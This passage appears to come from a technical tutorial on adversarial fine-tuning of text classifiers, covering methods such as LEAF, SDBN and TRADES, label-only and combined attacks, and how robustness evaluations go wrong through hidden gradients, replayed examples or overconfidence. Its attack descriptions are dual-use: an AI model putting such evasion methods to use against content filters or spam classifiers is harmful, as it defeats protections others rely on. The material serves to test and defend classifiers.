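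The method still has to search for edits. On a larger CLIP model, training on random edits (ρ = 1) raised robust accuracy on AG-News by 9.9 points, while searching with ρ = 50 raised it by 18.7. The final version of that model reached about 63% robust accuracy, up from 44.5%, and its accuracy on unaltered news fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. Although training used one edit per text, the model was also more robust than the original against attacks of up to five edits.

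These models had trained on image captions, not labelled news. They classified each news item by comparing its embedding with one picture for each category. The gains therefore carried over to a new kind of text, but a classifier fine-tuned directly on news may respond differently.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a filter that accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of dictionary words in the text, which rules out changing "bear" to "beer". Training without the filter lowered the larger model's image recognition accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the filter, accuracy fell much less, and robustness to text attacks still improved. Without the filter, the model is trained to treat "beer" as "bear", which plausibly explains the larger drop.

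### When the model returns only a label

All the methods so far except random noise need the classifier's scores. A defender always has them, but an outside attacker may see only labels, so it is useful to know how much protection withholding scores gives. Some attacks work without scores by first changing enough of the text to make the classifier err, then restoring the original words one by one for as long as the label stays wrong. Each query during restoration shows whether a particular change was necessary. Other methods use a local substitute model to guess which words matter.

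In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) combined such attacks because they noticed that different attacks succeed on different texts. They searched for a good sequence of three from a pool of seven. Each attack starts again from the original text with what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The sequence could change at most 10% of the words and had to keep the meaning close to the original. They chose it once, using a BERT model and 100 film reviews, and then used it unchanged on other models and datasets.

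The sequence succeeded against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 36.8% of AG-News texts, 44.8% of SST-2 sentences and 75.1% of longer reviews from Yelp. The SST-2 figure is low partly because the 10% limit on changes permits none in a sentence of fewer than ten words. Success rates against a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5 were between 41.2% and 64.2% on the same three datasets.

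A sequence of the three individually strongest attacks did worse than the chosen sequence. On questions from Yahoo Answers, it succeeded against Qwen2.5 on 49.5% of texts, compared with 56.5% for the chosen sequence. The strongest attacks tended to succeed on the same texts, while a weaker one could succeed on some that they missed. Similarly, training examples from several different generators may expose more weaknesses than examples from the best generator alone.

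Hiding the scores makes an attack harder but leaves many texts vulnerable. All these attacks replace words, so the percentages don't show how well character edits would work. But the backward search does not depend on words, so an attacker could restore characters in the same way. The budget of 1,000 queries is also small, and would not cover even one round of Charmer on the 50-character text above.

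### Fixed and regenerated examples

A defender can attack each training text once, using the classifier before adversarial fine-tuning, and save the results. The defender can also attack the current model again for every batch, as LEAF does. Regenerated examples match the training objective more closely, because its inner maximum depends on the current parameters. With a saved set, the classifier may learn that "terrib1e" means "terrible" but remain vulnerable to "terrlble", which no saved example contains.

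Regenerating the examples every epoch multiplies the attack time by the number of epochs. The main LEAF experiments used 80,000 captions, or 625 batches, for 30 epochs. At the speeds measured on the small CLIP model, attacking all the captions once would take about 20 hours with Charmer (*n* = 20) and about 34 minutes with LEAF (ρ = 50). Over 30 epochs, the attacks would take 26 days with Charmer and 17 hours with LEAF. A defender using a slow attack may have to reuse saved examples or regenerate them only every few epochs.

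It is uncertain how quickly saved examples become less effective. Gao and colleagues found that DeepWordBug texts made for one word-reading network cut the accuracy of similar networks from about 90% to between 20% and 50%, so some examples also work well against models they were not made for. These networks all converted misspelt words to "unknown", a shared weakness, and none had trained on such texts. By contrast, passages planted using HotFlip generally failed against other search models. Neither result comes from a classifier undergoing adversarial fine-tuning, where training is removing the weaknesses that the saved examples exploit.

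Saved examples require less computation, and people can also read them before training and remove those whose labels no longer fit. With regenerated examples, the defender has to rely on automatic filters such as LEAF's dictionary check. That check would accept "the film is nt good" as an edit of either "the film is not good" or "the film is now good". The first edit is harmless, but the second makes the intended word unclear.

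## Running the fine-tuning

### Preparing the training texts

Adversarial fine-tuning starts with choosing a perturbation set, which depends on who is likely to alter the text. Spammers, for example, use look-alike characters and inserted dots, while customers typing on a phone mostly hit neighbouring keys. The edit budget can be a fixed number, such as LEAF's single edit per text, or a share of the text's length, such as HotFlip's 20% of characters. A larger budget prepares the classifier for stronger attacks but also makes an altered text more likely to lose its original meaning.

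The defender then has to check that the labels still fit the altered texts. Automatic filters can remove edits that turn one dictionary word into another, but a person should also read a sample. For example, people can label a few hundred altered texts without seeing the originals. If they make clearly more mistakes than on unaltered texts, the perturbation set is too wide. When Cohen and colleagues deleted words from banking queries to test their classifiers, "How do I re-add a card to the app?" became "How do I re-add?", which no longer mentions a card, so training on it with its original label would teach the classifier to guess.

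Researchers differ widely on how much of the training data to alter. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial examples for 10% of the training data. Mądry and colleagues trained their image classifiers only on altered inputs, and Cohen and colleagues did the same with text after three epochs of ordinary training. A defender with no reason to prefer either extreme can start with half and adjust the share using validation results.

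### Two loss functions

The simplest loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy on the original text x and on its altered version x′:

$$L_{\text{sum}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(x',y)$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y. The weight λ has much the same effect as the share of altered texts. If a random 10% of texts are altered, the average loss is the same as with λ = 0.1 on every text.

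TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the label only for the original text. A second term penalises any change in the classifier's predictions:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid x')}$$

The sum over the categories c is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The weight β sets the importance of stable predictions.

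As an invented example, take a positive film review that a classifier rates 90% likely to be positive. After one typo, the figure is 30%. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 on the original and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 on the altered text. With λ = 0.5, the weighted sum is

$$0.5\times 0.105+0.5\times 1.204=0.655$$

The KL term is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.794. With β = 1, the TRADES loss is

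$$0.105+1\times 0.794=0.900$$

(rounded at the end), and with β = 5 it is 4.08.

The same change in the classifier can raise one loss and lower the other. Suppose the classifier's probability for the correct label falls from 90% to 60% on the original text and stays at 30% on the altered text. The weighted sum rises from 0.655 to 0.857 because the classifier has got worse on the original without improving on the altered text. The TRADES loss with β = 1 falls from 0.900 to 0.703 because the two predictions are now closer together. A high β can therefore make predictions more stable at the expense of confidence on ordinary text. The penalty is also zero if the classifier is equally wrong about both versions, so it encourages only k-robustness, and the first term alone trains the classifier to predict the correct label.

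Training with a loss of this form can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered text. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, used one to train BERT on film reviews, with β = 10, the value that gave the best robust accuracy. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 38.1% to 74.8%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.1% to 74.6% or 78.1% (the paper gives both figures). Someone whose classifier is rarely attacked would probably want a much lower β.

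In the inner search, Dong and colleagues also looked for the version of the text that most changed the classifier's predictions from those on the original, without using the label. An attack that uses the label may leave traces of it in the altered text, and the classifier can then learn to rely on those traces instead of the review, a problem called label leaking.

### Training and choosing a checkpoint

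The training loop is otherwise ordinary. Each iteration generates or loads the altered texts for a batch, computes the loss and updates the parameters. Dong and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning often takes several times as many iterations to converge as normal fine-tuning, and they allowed up to 20 epochs. Their method took about 10 hours on one GPU for the film reviews and 40 for a larger collection of sentence pairs.

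Longer training also gives the classifier more time to overfit, so the last checkpoint may not be the best one. Dong and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, while Turbal and colleagues selected on ordinary validation accuracy. Either rule can go wrong by itself. Take three checkpoints with invented scores:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on unaltered validation text | Robust accuracy on validation text |
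|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 41% |
| B | 93.2% | 58% |
| C | 90.1% | 60% |

A defender who chooses by ordinary accuracy would pick A, which is easy to attack. Choosing by robust accuracy would lead to C, which loses three points on ordinary text to gain two under attack. A defender who decides in advance to stay within one point of the best ordinary accuracy would choose B. The attack on the validation texts should search for harmful edits, since random noise would make most checkpoints look safe. A few hundred texts are enough, and keep the computation manageable, if every checkpoint is tested on the same ones.

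### A worked case: SDBN

Cohen and colleagues' method, SDBN ("Small Data, Big Noise"), adds adversarial training to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters and leaves most or all of the pretrained ones unchanged. The best-known version is LoRA, which learns two thin matrices A and B for a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and replaces W₀ with W₀ + AB. With Cohen and colleagues' setting for BERT, LoRA trains 18,432 numbers for a 768 × 768 matrix instead of 589,824. They also tested Adapter, which inserts small trainable layers, and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms.

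The variant for character-level attacks, SDBN-h, works as follows.

1. Train for three epochs on unaltered text.
2. Run the model on a batch of 32 texts and compute g, the gradient of the loss at the embeddings.
3. Split the batch. In one part, move every coordinate of the embeddings by ε = 0.0001 in the direction given by the sign of g.
4. For each text in the other part, list the possible character edits of one type and use g to choose among them.
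5. Compute the loss on the altered versions with their original labels and update the trainable parameters.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 10 to 20 epochs.

The seven types of edit are deleting, inserting, doubling or swapping characters, changing a letter's case, substituting a Cyrillic look-alike, and respelling by sound ("fone" for "phone"). The gradient comes from the loss on the original texts, but the update leaves that loss out, so λ is 1 in the weighted sum. If the embedding noise fails to raise the loss, the method divides ε by ten and tries again. Accuracy was 57.6% when Cohen and colleagues added noise at the embeddings, but only 6% to 7% when they added it to one of three deeper layers.

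Plain SDBN omits step 4 and applies embedding noise to the whole batch. Another variant, SDBN-p, is for tasks such as question answering. It has a language model write several altered versions of each training text, then trains on the one with the highest loss.

Cohen and colleagues tested character noise on BLESS, a set of word pairs that the classifier sorts by how their meanings are related. They used LoRA to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3, a later model in the BERT family, on 1,000 unaltered examples. Their comparison included NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings.

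| Method | Unaltered | Deleted characters | Swapped characters | Doubled characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 89.81% | 60.67% | 56.82% | 68.51% |
| NEFTune | 89.08% | 61.19% | 57.22% | 69.42% |
| SDBN (embedding noise only) | 89.83% | 60.84% | 57.22% | 68.66% |
| SDBN-h (noise and character edits) | 89.61% | 65.14% | 62.80% | 72.54% |

Embedding noise alone, which cannot reproduce token splitting, improved accuracy on misspelt text by at most 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Adding character edits raised it by 4 to 6 points, with almost no loss on unaltered text.

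SDBN-h still lost 27 points when the test swapped characters, even though its training included all three types of edit in the table. The test applied noise instead of searching for the most harmful edit, so a deliberate attacker would probably do more damage.

To test word-level noise, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on a small part of Banking77, a collection of customer queries. Plain SDBN raised LoRA's accuracy by 18.8 points on text with replaced words, 18.7 with deleted words and 17.1 with swapped words. These gains look far larger than those for character noise, but accuracy on unaltered queries rose even more, by 23.6 points, so the gap between clean and noisy text widened. SDBN mainly produced a better classifier from very few examples, and some of that improvement carried over to noisy text.

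With BERT and LoRA on Banking77, SDBN helped more when there was less training data, which supports this reading. It raised accuracy on unaltered text from 36.29% to 43.30% with 5% of the training data, but only from 91.56% to 91.77% with all of it. Cohen and colleagues compared SDBN with ordinary training in 60 combinations of dataset, data size and fine-tuning method. SDBN scored higher in 56 of them, often by less than a point.

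SDBN-h takes little compute to run because it uses the same gradient for both parts of the batch. A training step with LoRA took 171 milliseconds, compared with 116 for ordinary training and 163 for plain SDBN, and used almost no extra memory. A defender who has little labelled data and expects typos has good reason to try it, but the results do not establish how it performs against an attacker who searches for edits that fool the classifier.

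### Adversarial examples in transfer learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on one task before fine-tuning it on another with less data. Turbal and colleagues studied this kind of transfer learning with three tasks: detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They trained models on 12,000 texts from one task and then on 600 from the target task, and tested them against two word-level attacks, TextFooler and A2T.

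The extra stage usually made the models easier to attack, even when it made them more accurate. For BERT on gender bias, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, while the average attack success rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8%. The success rate increased in 11 of BERT's 12 combinations of task order and attack.

To see whether adversarial examples would help, the researchers trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias, in that order, once normally and once with 10% adversarial examples. They then tested each final model on all three tasks. These are the results under A2T.

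| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, 10% adversarial | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, 10% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 69.94% | 69.78% | 21.55% | 25.30% |
| Political bias | 62.42% | 68.18% | 29.73% | 28.18% |
| Gender bias | 70.60% | 68.59% | 33.10% | 26.43% |

The adversarial examples reduced attack success clearly on the last task and slightly on the second, but increased it on the first. Turbal and colleagues conclude that the benefit was greatest on the first dataset, which is inconsistent with these figures. Robust accuracy on hate speech was also lower with adversarial examples (52.51%) than without them (55.04%). The model did retain its earlier tasks better with adversarial examples. Between the end of training on political bias and the final test, its accuracy on that task fell by 1 point with them and by 7 without them.

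The results for TextFooler are harder to use. After ordinary training, BERT's final accuracy on hate speech was 70.21%, falling to 31.21% under attack. This implies an attack success rate of about 56%, but the paper reports 78.51%. Some of the figures for a larger model, GPT-2-large, are identical with and without adversarial training, which suggests an error in the tables. The BERT results under A2T are more consistent, but they come from only one order of tasks, and none of the experiments used character edits.

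### Forgetting what pretraining taught

Fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned about language in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Two papers from 2021 reached opposite conclusions about whether adversarial fine-tuning makes this worse.

Dong and colleagues measured the distance between BERT's pretrained parameters and its parameters during adversarial fine-tuning on film reviews. The distance grew throughout training and ended larger when a higher β put more weight on robustness. They argue that the parameters have to change more because adversarial examples look unlike the pretraining text, and that the longer training increases the distance further.

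Their remedy, RIFT, adds a term that ties the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one. It trains the model so that its internal features for an altered text match the pretrained model's features for the original version better than they match its features for other texts with the same label. RIFT raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.2% under one attack and from 68.3% to 70.1% under the other, and also improved accuracy on unaltered reviews. A simpler remedy, which penalises distance from the pretrained parameters, raised accuracy under one attack but lowered it under the other.

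In *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021) found that adversarial fine-tuning preserved more of BERT's knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks, with and without embedding noise built in 20 gradient steps, and then tested how well it retained its original abilities.

One test hid a word in each sentence and compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original BERT. The models trained on this noise stayed closer to the original on all four tasks. In another test, the models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word, such as matching "himself" or "herself" to the right noun. The original BERT chose correctly in 95.3% of pairs, compared with 65.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on AG-News and 90.7% after adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers could also recover the grammatical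 structure of sentences better from the internal representations of the adversarially fine-tuned models.

Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang attribute the difference to the influence of individual words. In an ordinary sentiment classifier, a word such as "stunning" could dominate the representation of the whole sentence, which then held little information about how the other words fit together. Adversarial training spread the influence more evenly across words. It also made the models more dependent on word order. Shuffling the words of one dataset reduced accuracy by 24 points after adversarial training and by 16 after ordinary training.

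The researchers chose the noise size using one of the grammar tests they report, which weakens this evidence. The advantage also appeared on tests they did not use for tuning, though it was small or absent on DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Dong and colleagues measured how far the parameters moved, while Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang measured the models' abilities directly. Dong and colleagues call parameter movement an imperfect proxy for changes in a model's behaviour. Parameters can move a long way without changing the model's predictions, and a small movement can make the model lose an ability.

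The two studies also trained at very different strengths. Dong and colleagues trained against blends of synonyms that could replace any word, and scores on unaltered reviews fell by about 15 points or more. The embedding noise in the other study was mild and lowered scores by at most 0.6 points. Mild noise may keep a model from relying on a few words, while training against a large perturbation set may pull it away from useful features. Neither paper tested character edits. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang ran no attacks at all, so their results do not show that better grammar makes a classifier more robust.

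Later work gives some support to both sides. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) used adversarial noise during pretraining, then kept the encoder, which represents the text, and trained new prediction layers for each task. The resulting models set new records on several difficult benchmarks, so adversarial training had not removed useful features from the encoder. However, pretraining rewards general knowledge of language, whereas fine-tuning on one task does not. In the transfer-learning study, adversarial examples helped BERT retain earlier tasks, but the researchers did not test its general knowledge of language.

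The SDBN results give some support to Dong and colleagues' concern. On the small set of banking queries, SDBN improved accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA but only 0.9 with full fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overfits the adversarial examples, whereas LoRA leaves the pretrained weights intact. But full fine-tuning may have started at a higher accuracy, with less room to improve. LoRA gained 23.6 points on unaltered text, so its accuracy there must have started at 76.4% or lower.

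A defender can look for harmful forgetting by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same data without adversarial examples. If the adversarially trained copy is much less accurate on unaltered text, lowering β, reducing the edit budget or switching to LoRA may recover some of the lost accuracy.

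## Testing a fine-tuned classifier

Accuracy on unaltered text shows whether adversarial fine-tuning has damaged a classifier, but not whether it has made the classifier harder to attack. To test that, the defender has to run several attacks on several models, including at least one attack not used in training. The results fit in a table with one row per model and one column per attack. The robust accuracies in this example are invented.

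| Model fine-tuned on | No attack | Letter replacements | Letter swaps | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 93% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| Unaltered text plus extra copies of it | 93% | 33% | 36% | 41% |
| Text with letter replacements | 92% | 61% | 47% | 42% |
| Text with letter swaps | 92% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The diagonal cells show the scores when training and attack use the same kind of edit, here 61% and 63%. A low score there means that training failed to protect even against the kind of edit it used. The off-diagonal cells show how well robustness transfers to other kinds of edit. Training on replacements gave some protection against swaps (47%), and training on swaps gave some against replacements (45%). No model was trained on synonyms, and the scores in the synonym column are almost the same for every model, so neither kind of character training helped against synonym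 attacks.

Adding adversarial examples gives a classifier more rows to train on, and the extra training may itself affect robustness. The model trained on extra copies controls for this by using the same number of extra rows, all unaltered, as in *Antares-Smaug*. Compared with this control, training on replacements gained 28 points against replacements, not 31.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports part of such a table for DeBERTa on film reviews. Adding DeepWordBug examples to the training data raised robust accuracy from 20.1% to 37.4% against DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 points against three word-level attacks. The smaller gains could come partly from the extra training, and a control would show whether they do.

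### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate alone can favour the worse classifier. Suppose that a defender tests two models on the same 1,000 texts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 920 | 800 |
| Lost under attack | 184 | 144 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 18% |
| Still correct under attack | 736 | 656 |
| Robust accuracy | 73.6% | 65.6% |

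Model B has the lower attack success rate but classifies 80 fewer texts correctly under attack. The attack success rate excludes texts that a model misclassifies before the attack, and model B misclassifies 200 texts at that stage, compared with 80 for model A. Many of those 200 are probably borderline texts that an attacker could easily have flipped. A classifier's attack success rate can therefore fall because the classifier has become less accurate on unmodified texts.

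The two measures are linked by accuracy on unaltered text:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{unaltered accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

For model A, this gives 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736. If a report gives only the attack success rate, readers cannot work out how many texts the classifier gets right.

Averaging over attacks can also overstate robustness. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 texts, the average robust accuracy is 70%. But if only 10 texts are broken by both, an attacker who tries both attacks will break 50, leaving a robust accuracy of 50%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends scoring each text by the most successful attack on it.

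### Replayed and rerun attacks

Adversarial examples saved from one model can be replayed against the next without a new search. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, tested how far the results of such replays can be trusted. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on long film reviews, attacked each with TextFooler and saved the altered reviews. They then repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the random seed.

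| Model | Accuracy on saved examples | Accuracy when the attack is rerun |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original seed | 3.48% | 3.48% |
| BERT, new seed | 76.64% | 1.64% |
| RoBERTa, original seed | 1.84% | 1.84% |
| RoBERTa, new seed | 77.46% | 3.48% |

The new models were not meaningfully more robust. Their accuracy on the saved examples was more than 70 points higher because TextFooler had found weaknesses specific to the original models.

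Replaying is even less informative after adversarial fine-tuning. If the saved examples were in the training data, the test measures only whether the classifier learned them. Si and colleagues found that adversarially fine-tuned models did well on replayed examples, but when they reran TextFooler against BERT, its accuracy was 3.07%, compared with 1.64% without the extra training examples. The training can help in other cases, such as RoBERTa on AG-News, where accuracy under a rerun attack rose from 25.53% to 44.61%. Papers do not always specify the test, and Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out which one they had used.

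*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. After training on ten altered copies of the data made with a fixed model, the classifier lost 46.8% of its correct answers when the attack was rerun at the largest noise setting, compared with 2.4% when the examples were regenerated during training.

Saved examples are useful for representing an attacker who cannot query the target. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) attacked three models, kept the texts for which the attack had fooled all three, and measured other models' accuracy on the altered versions. This filtering removes examples that exploit a single model's quirks, but an attacker who can query the target may still reduce its accuracy much more.

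### Searching harder than in training

An attacker can spend hours on one text, but the search run during training cannot, so the test should use a stronger search. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness, even if that attack was once the strongest available, because the classifier has been tuned against it. A defender who trained with LEAF could test with Charmer, as LEAF's developers did, and also with an attack that works differently.

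The defender can check whether a search is thorough enough by doubling its number of candidates or steps. If it then breaks more texts, the original search was too short. On short texts, the defender can also run an exhaustive search to find any breakable texts that the faster search missed. The 50-character text in the Charmer example has at most 6,161 one-edit versions, so testing every version of 100 such texts takes about 616,000 classifier runs.

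The tester should search for typos that fool the classifier rather than rely on random ones. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate attacker might find one quickly. The tester should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a method is hard to keep secret.

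### Classifiers that hide their gradients

A gradient-guided attack can fail even when harmful edits exist, because the gradients are zero or point in unhelpful directions. One cause is extreme confidence in the classifier's predictions. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct category's raw score is p − 1, where p is that category's probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once that score leads the others by about 17, which makes this gradient zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in trained classifiers of voting data and traced them to the limits of computer arithmetic.

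A query-based attack can expose a classifier with hidden gradients because it measures how each edit changes the output. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so gradient attacks should succeed at least as often as query attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists query attacks succeeding more often than gradient attacks as a sign of hidden gradients.

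However, extreme confidence can also defeat query attacks that read probabilities. A classifier converts its raw scores l into probabilities with

$$p_c=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

where T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Lowering T makes the classifier more confident without changing any label. As an invented example with two categories, suppose that the correct one leads by 4, which gives a probability of 98.2%. An edit cuts the lead to 2 and the probability to 88.1%, so the attacker can see that the edit helped. With T = 0.05, the same leads become 80 and 40, and both probabilities round to 100%. The edit has done just as much damage, but the attacker can no longer see it.

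Raina and colleagues made a film-review classifier overconfident in this way. Its robust accuracy against DeepWordBug appeared to rise from 20.11% to 65.60%, although it gave every text the same label as before. They then rescaled the classifier with the temperature that best fitted the correct labels of some validation texts, and attacked the rescaled version. When they gave the altered texts to the overconfident classifier, its accuracy fell to 21.64%. DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method, had accidentally produced an overconfident classifier, whose robust accuracy fell from 66.73% to 22.89% in the same test.

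Defenders can avoid the problem by rescaling the probabilities before the attack or by using an attack that compares raw scores. They can also use a label-only attack, since temperature does not affect labels. Raina and colleagues made one classifier extremely underconfident, and rescaling on validation texts did not fully expose its vulnerability. Its robust accuracy was still 31.52%, and fell to 21.98% only when they chose the temperature that made the attack most effective.

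*Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation, a defence thought to hide gradients, barely protected text classifiers. The paper suggests that one reason is that hiding gradients matters less when an attack uses them only to rank words.

### Edit budgets and human checks

The defender should test several edit budgets, because robust accuracy should fall as the budget grows. It should reach zero with unlimited edits, since the attacker could then replace the whole text with one from another category.

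The number of edits an attack makes is also worth reporting. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in a news text but changed 4.18% on average. In the film-review experiments by Si and colleagues, adversarial training reduced RoBERTa's accuracy under PWWS, another word-level attack, from 28.07% to 24.80%. But the attack had to change 49.36% of the words, up from 37.48%, so the trained model might have done better under a strict limit on edits.

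Replacing half the words in a review may change which label is correct, so people need to check the altered texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues selected 600 news texts that their classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each category, and altered half of them so that the classifier mislabelled them. At least three crowd workers labelled each text. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered texts and 85.71% on the altered ones.

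The 85.71% for altered texts was only 1.78 points below the figure for unaltered texts, so most of the workers' roughly 14% disagreement with the labels did not come from the attack. A few texts may still have changed meaning without much effect on the average. The result also applies only to HotFlip's edits, which could not turn one known word into another.

The defender should repeat the human check after adversarial fine-tuning, because once a classifier resists harmless typos, a larger share of the remaining successful attacks may change the text's meaning. Suppose people find such a change in 10% of the 184 texts on which attacks fooled model A. About 18 of those results are then not errors, and robust accuracy is closer to 75.4% than 73.6%, unless the attacker could have fooled the classifier on the same texts with edits that preserve the meaning.

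### Seeds and intervals

Robustness can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. For three ordinary RoBERTa models, Si and colleagues measured 15.98%, 17.21% and 27.46% accuracy on film reviews under the PWWS attack. Three ordinary BERT models ranged from 23.36% to 30.12%. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under the same attack by only 1.64 points, which could easily be due to the seed. Raina and colleagues gained 17 points from DeepWordBug training, with a spread of less than 1 point between runs, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

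The choice of test texts adds uncertainty. If a classifier has 60% robust accuracy on 500 texts, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.3 points either way. A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two models tested on the same texts. It draws 500 of the texts at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in robust accuracy. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The interval does not cover variation between seeds, so the defender also needs repeated training runs.

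### Signs of a false result

Each of these signs suggests that a classifier is less robust than its score.

| Sign | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Query attacks succeed more often than gradient attacks | Hidden gradients | Use a label-only attack, and examples made on an ordinary fine-tuned copy |
| A long search succeeds less often than a single step | A stuck search or a bug | Plot the success rate against the number of steps |
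| Random edits fool the classifier where the search failed | A weak search | Try thousands of random edits on each of about 100 texts |
| Success stops rising as the edit budget grows | A faulty attack | Allow unlimited edits and check that success reaches 100% |
| Confidence is almost always near 100%, or near chance | Probabilities that cannot guide a search | Change the temperature and rerun the attack |
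| The same text gets different answers on different runs | Randomness that disrupts the search | Fix the random choices, then average over many of them |
| The classifier does well only on saved examples | Memorised or outdated examples | Rerun the attack on the current model |
| The control is about as robust as the trained model | A benefit from extra training alone | Compare the two over several seeds |

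*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference* (2023) tested a text classifier that hid random words before making its prediction. The classifier looked most robust when it used one random selection of words, and became easier to attack when it averaged its predictions over more selections. Most of its apparent robustness therefore came from randomness disrupting the attack's search.

The published evaluation of Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, had two warning signs. The classifier was more accurate against a 100-step attack than against a one-step attack, and the evaluation included no gradient-free attacks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke the defence after fixing one line of its code.

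A classifier can also pass the usual checks and still be easy to attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of five common signs of hidden gradients, but it failed against an attack that accounted for the noise when estimating gradients. Defenders therefore also need to work out why standard attacks fail on their classifier and design an attack that overcomes that cause.

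## What white-box and black-box fine-tuning each protect against

Ebrahimi and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of training in the original HotFlip experiments. They trained a character-level network, without pretraining, on AG-News in four ways and attacked every version with the same gradient-guided beam search, which could only replace characters. One version trained only on unaltered text. Each of the other three also trained on either random letter replacements, replacements from HotFlip's one-shot search, or Miyato and colleagues' embedding noise, adapted to characters.

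| Training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text only | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Random replacements (black-box) | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Embedding noise (white-box) | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip replacements (white-box) | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

(The last column follows from the other two, assuming that the success rate covers only articles that the network classified correctly before the attack.)

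Random replacements gave almost no protection against this attack. HotFlip replacements gave much more, but the attack still succeeded on over two-thirds of the articles, because beam search is stronger than one-shot search. Embedding noise also worked better than random replacements, even though it doesn't correspond to actual characters, probably because its direction comes from the gradient.

HotFlip training also lowered the error on unaltered text by 0.62 percentage points, or about 47 of the 7,600 test articles. The paper reports one figure per method, so the random seed could account for a difference of that size.

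All four versions were tested only against the beam search. The results therefore don't show whether training on random replacements protects a classifier against random replacements, which matters to anyone worried about ordinary typos.

### Random and gradient-chosen edits in translation

Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of training against both kinds of edit in character-level translation. Their models translated TED talks into English and were scored in BLEU, where higher is better. Two of the training methods used the same four edits (replacement, insertion, deletion and swap) in the same proportions, which they took from collections of real spelling mistakes. The black-box method applied the edits at random, while the white-box method used the gradient to choose the most harmful edit for each word.

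The table gives all the results for French. Each row is a training method and each column is a kind of test text.

| Added to training | Unaltered | Human errors | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Random edits | White-box edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Human errors | 26.35 | 33.23 | 11.16 | 5.32 | 8.28 | 6.65 | 15.16 |
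| Keyboard typos | 33.02 | 17.30 | 35.97 | 4.63 | 7.00 | 5.17 | 17.17 |
| Scrambled words | 36.06 | 18.54 | 8.31 | 36.10 | 8.76 | 7.14 | 19.14 |
| Random edits (black-box) | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
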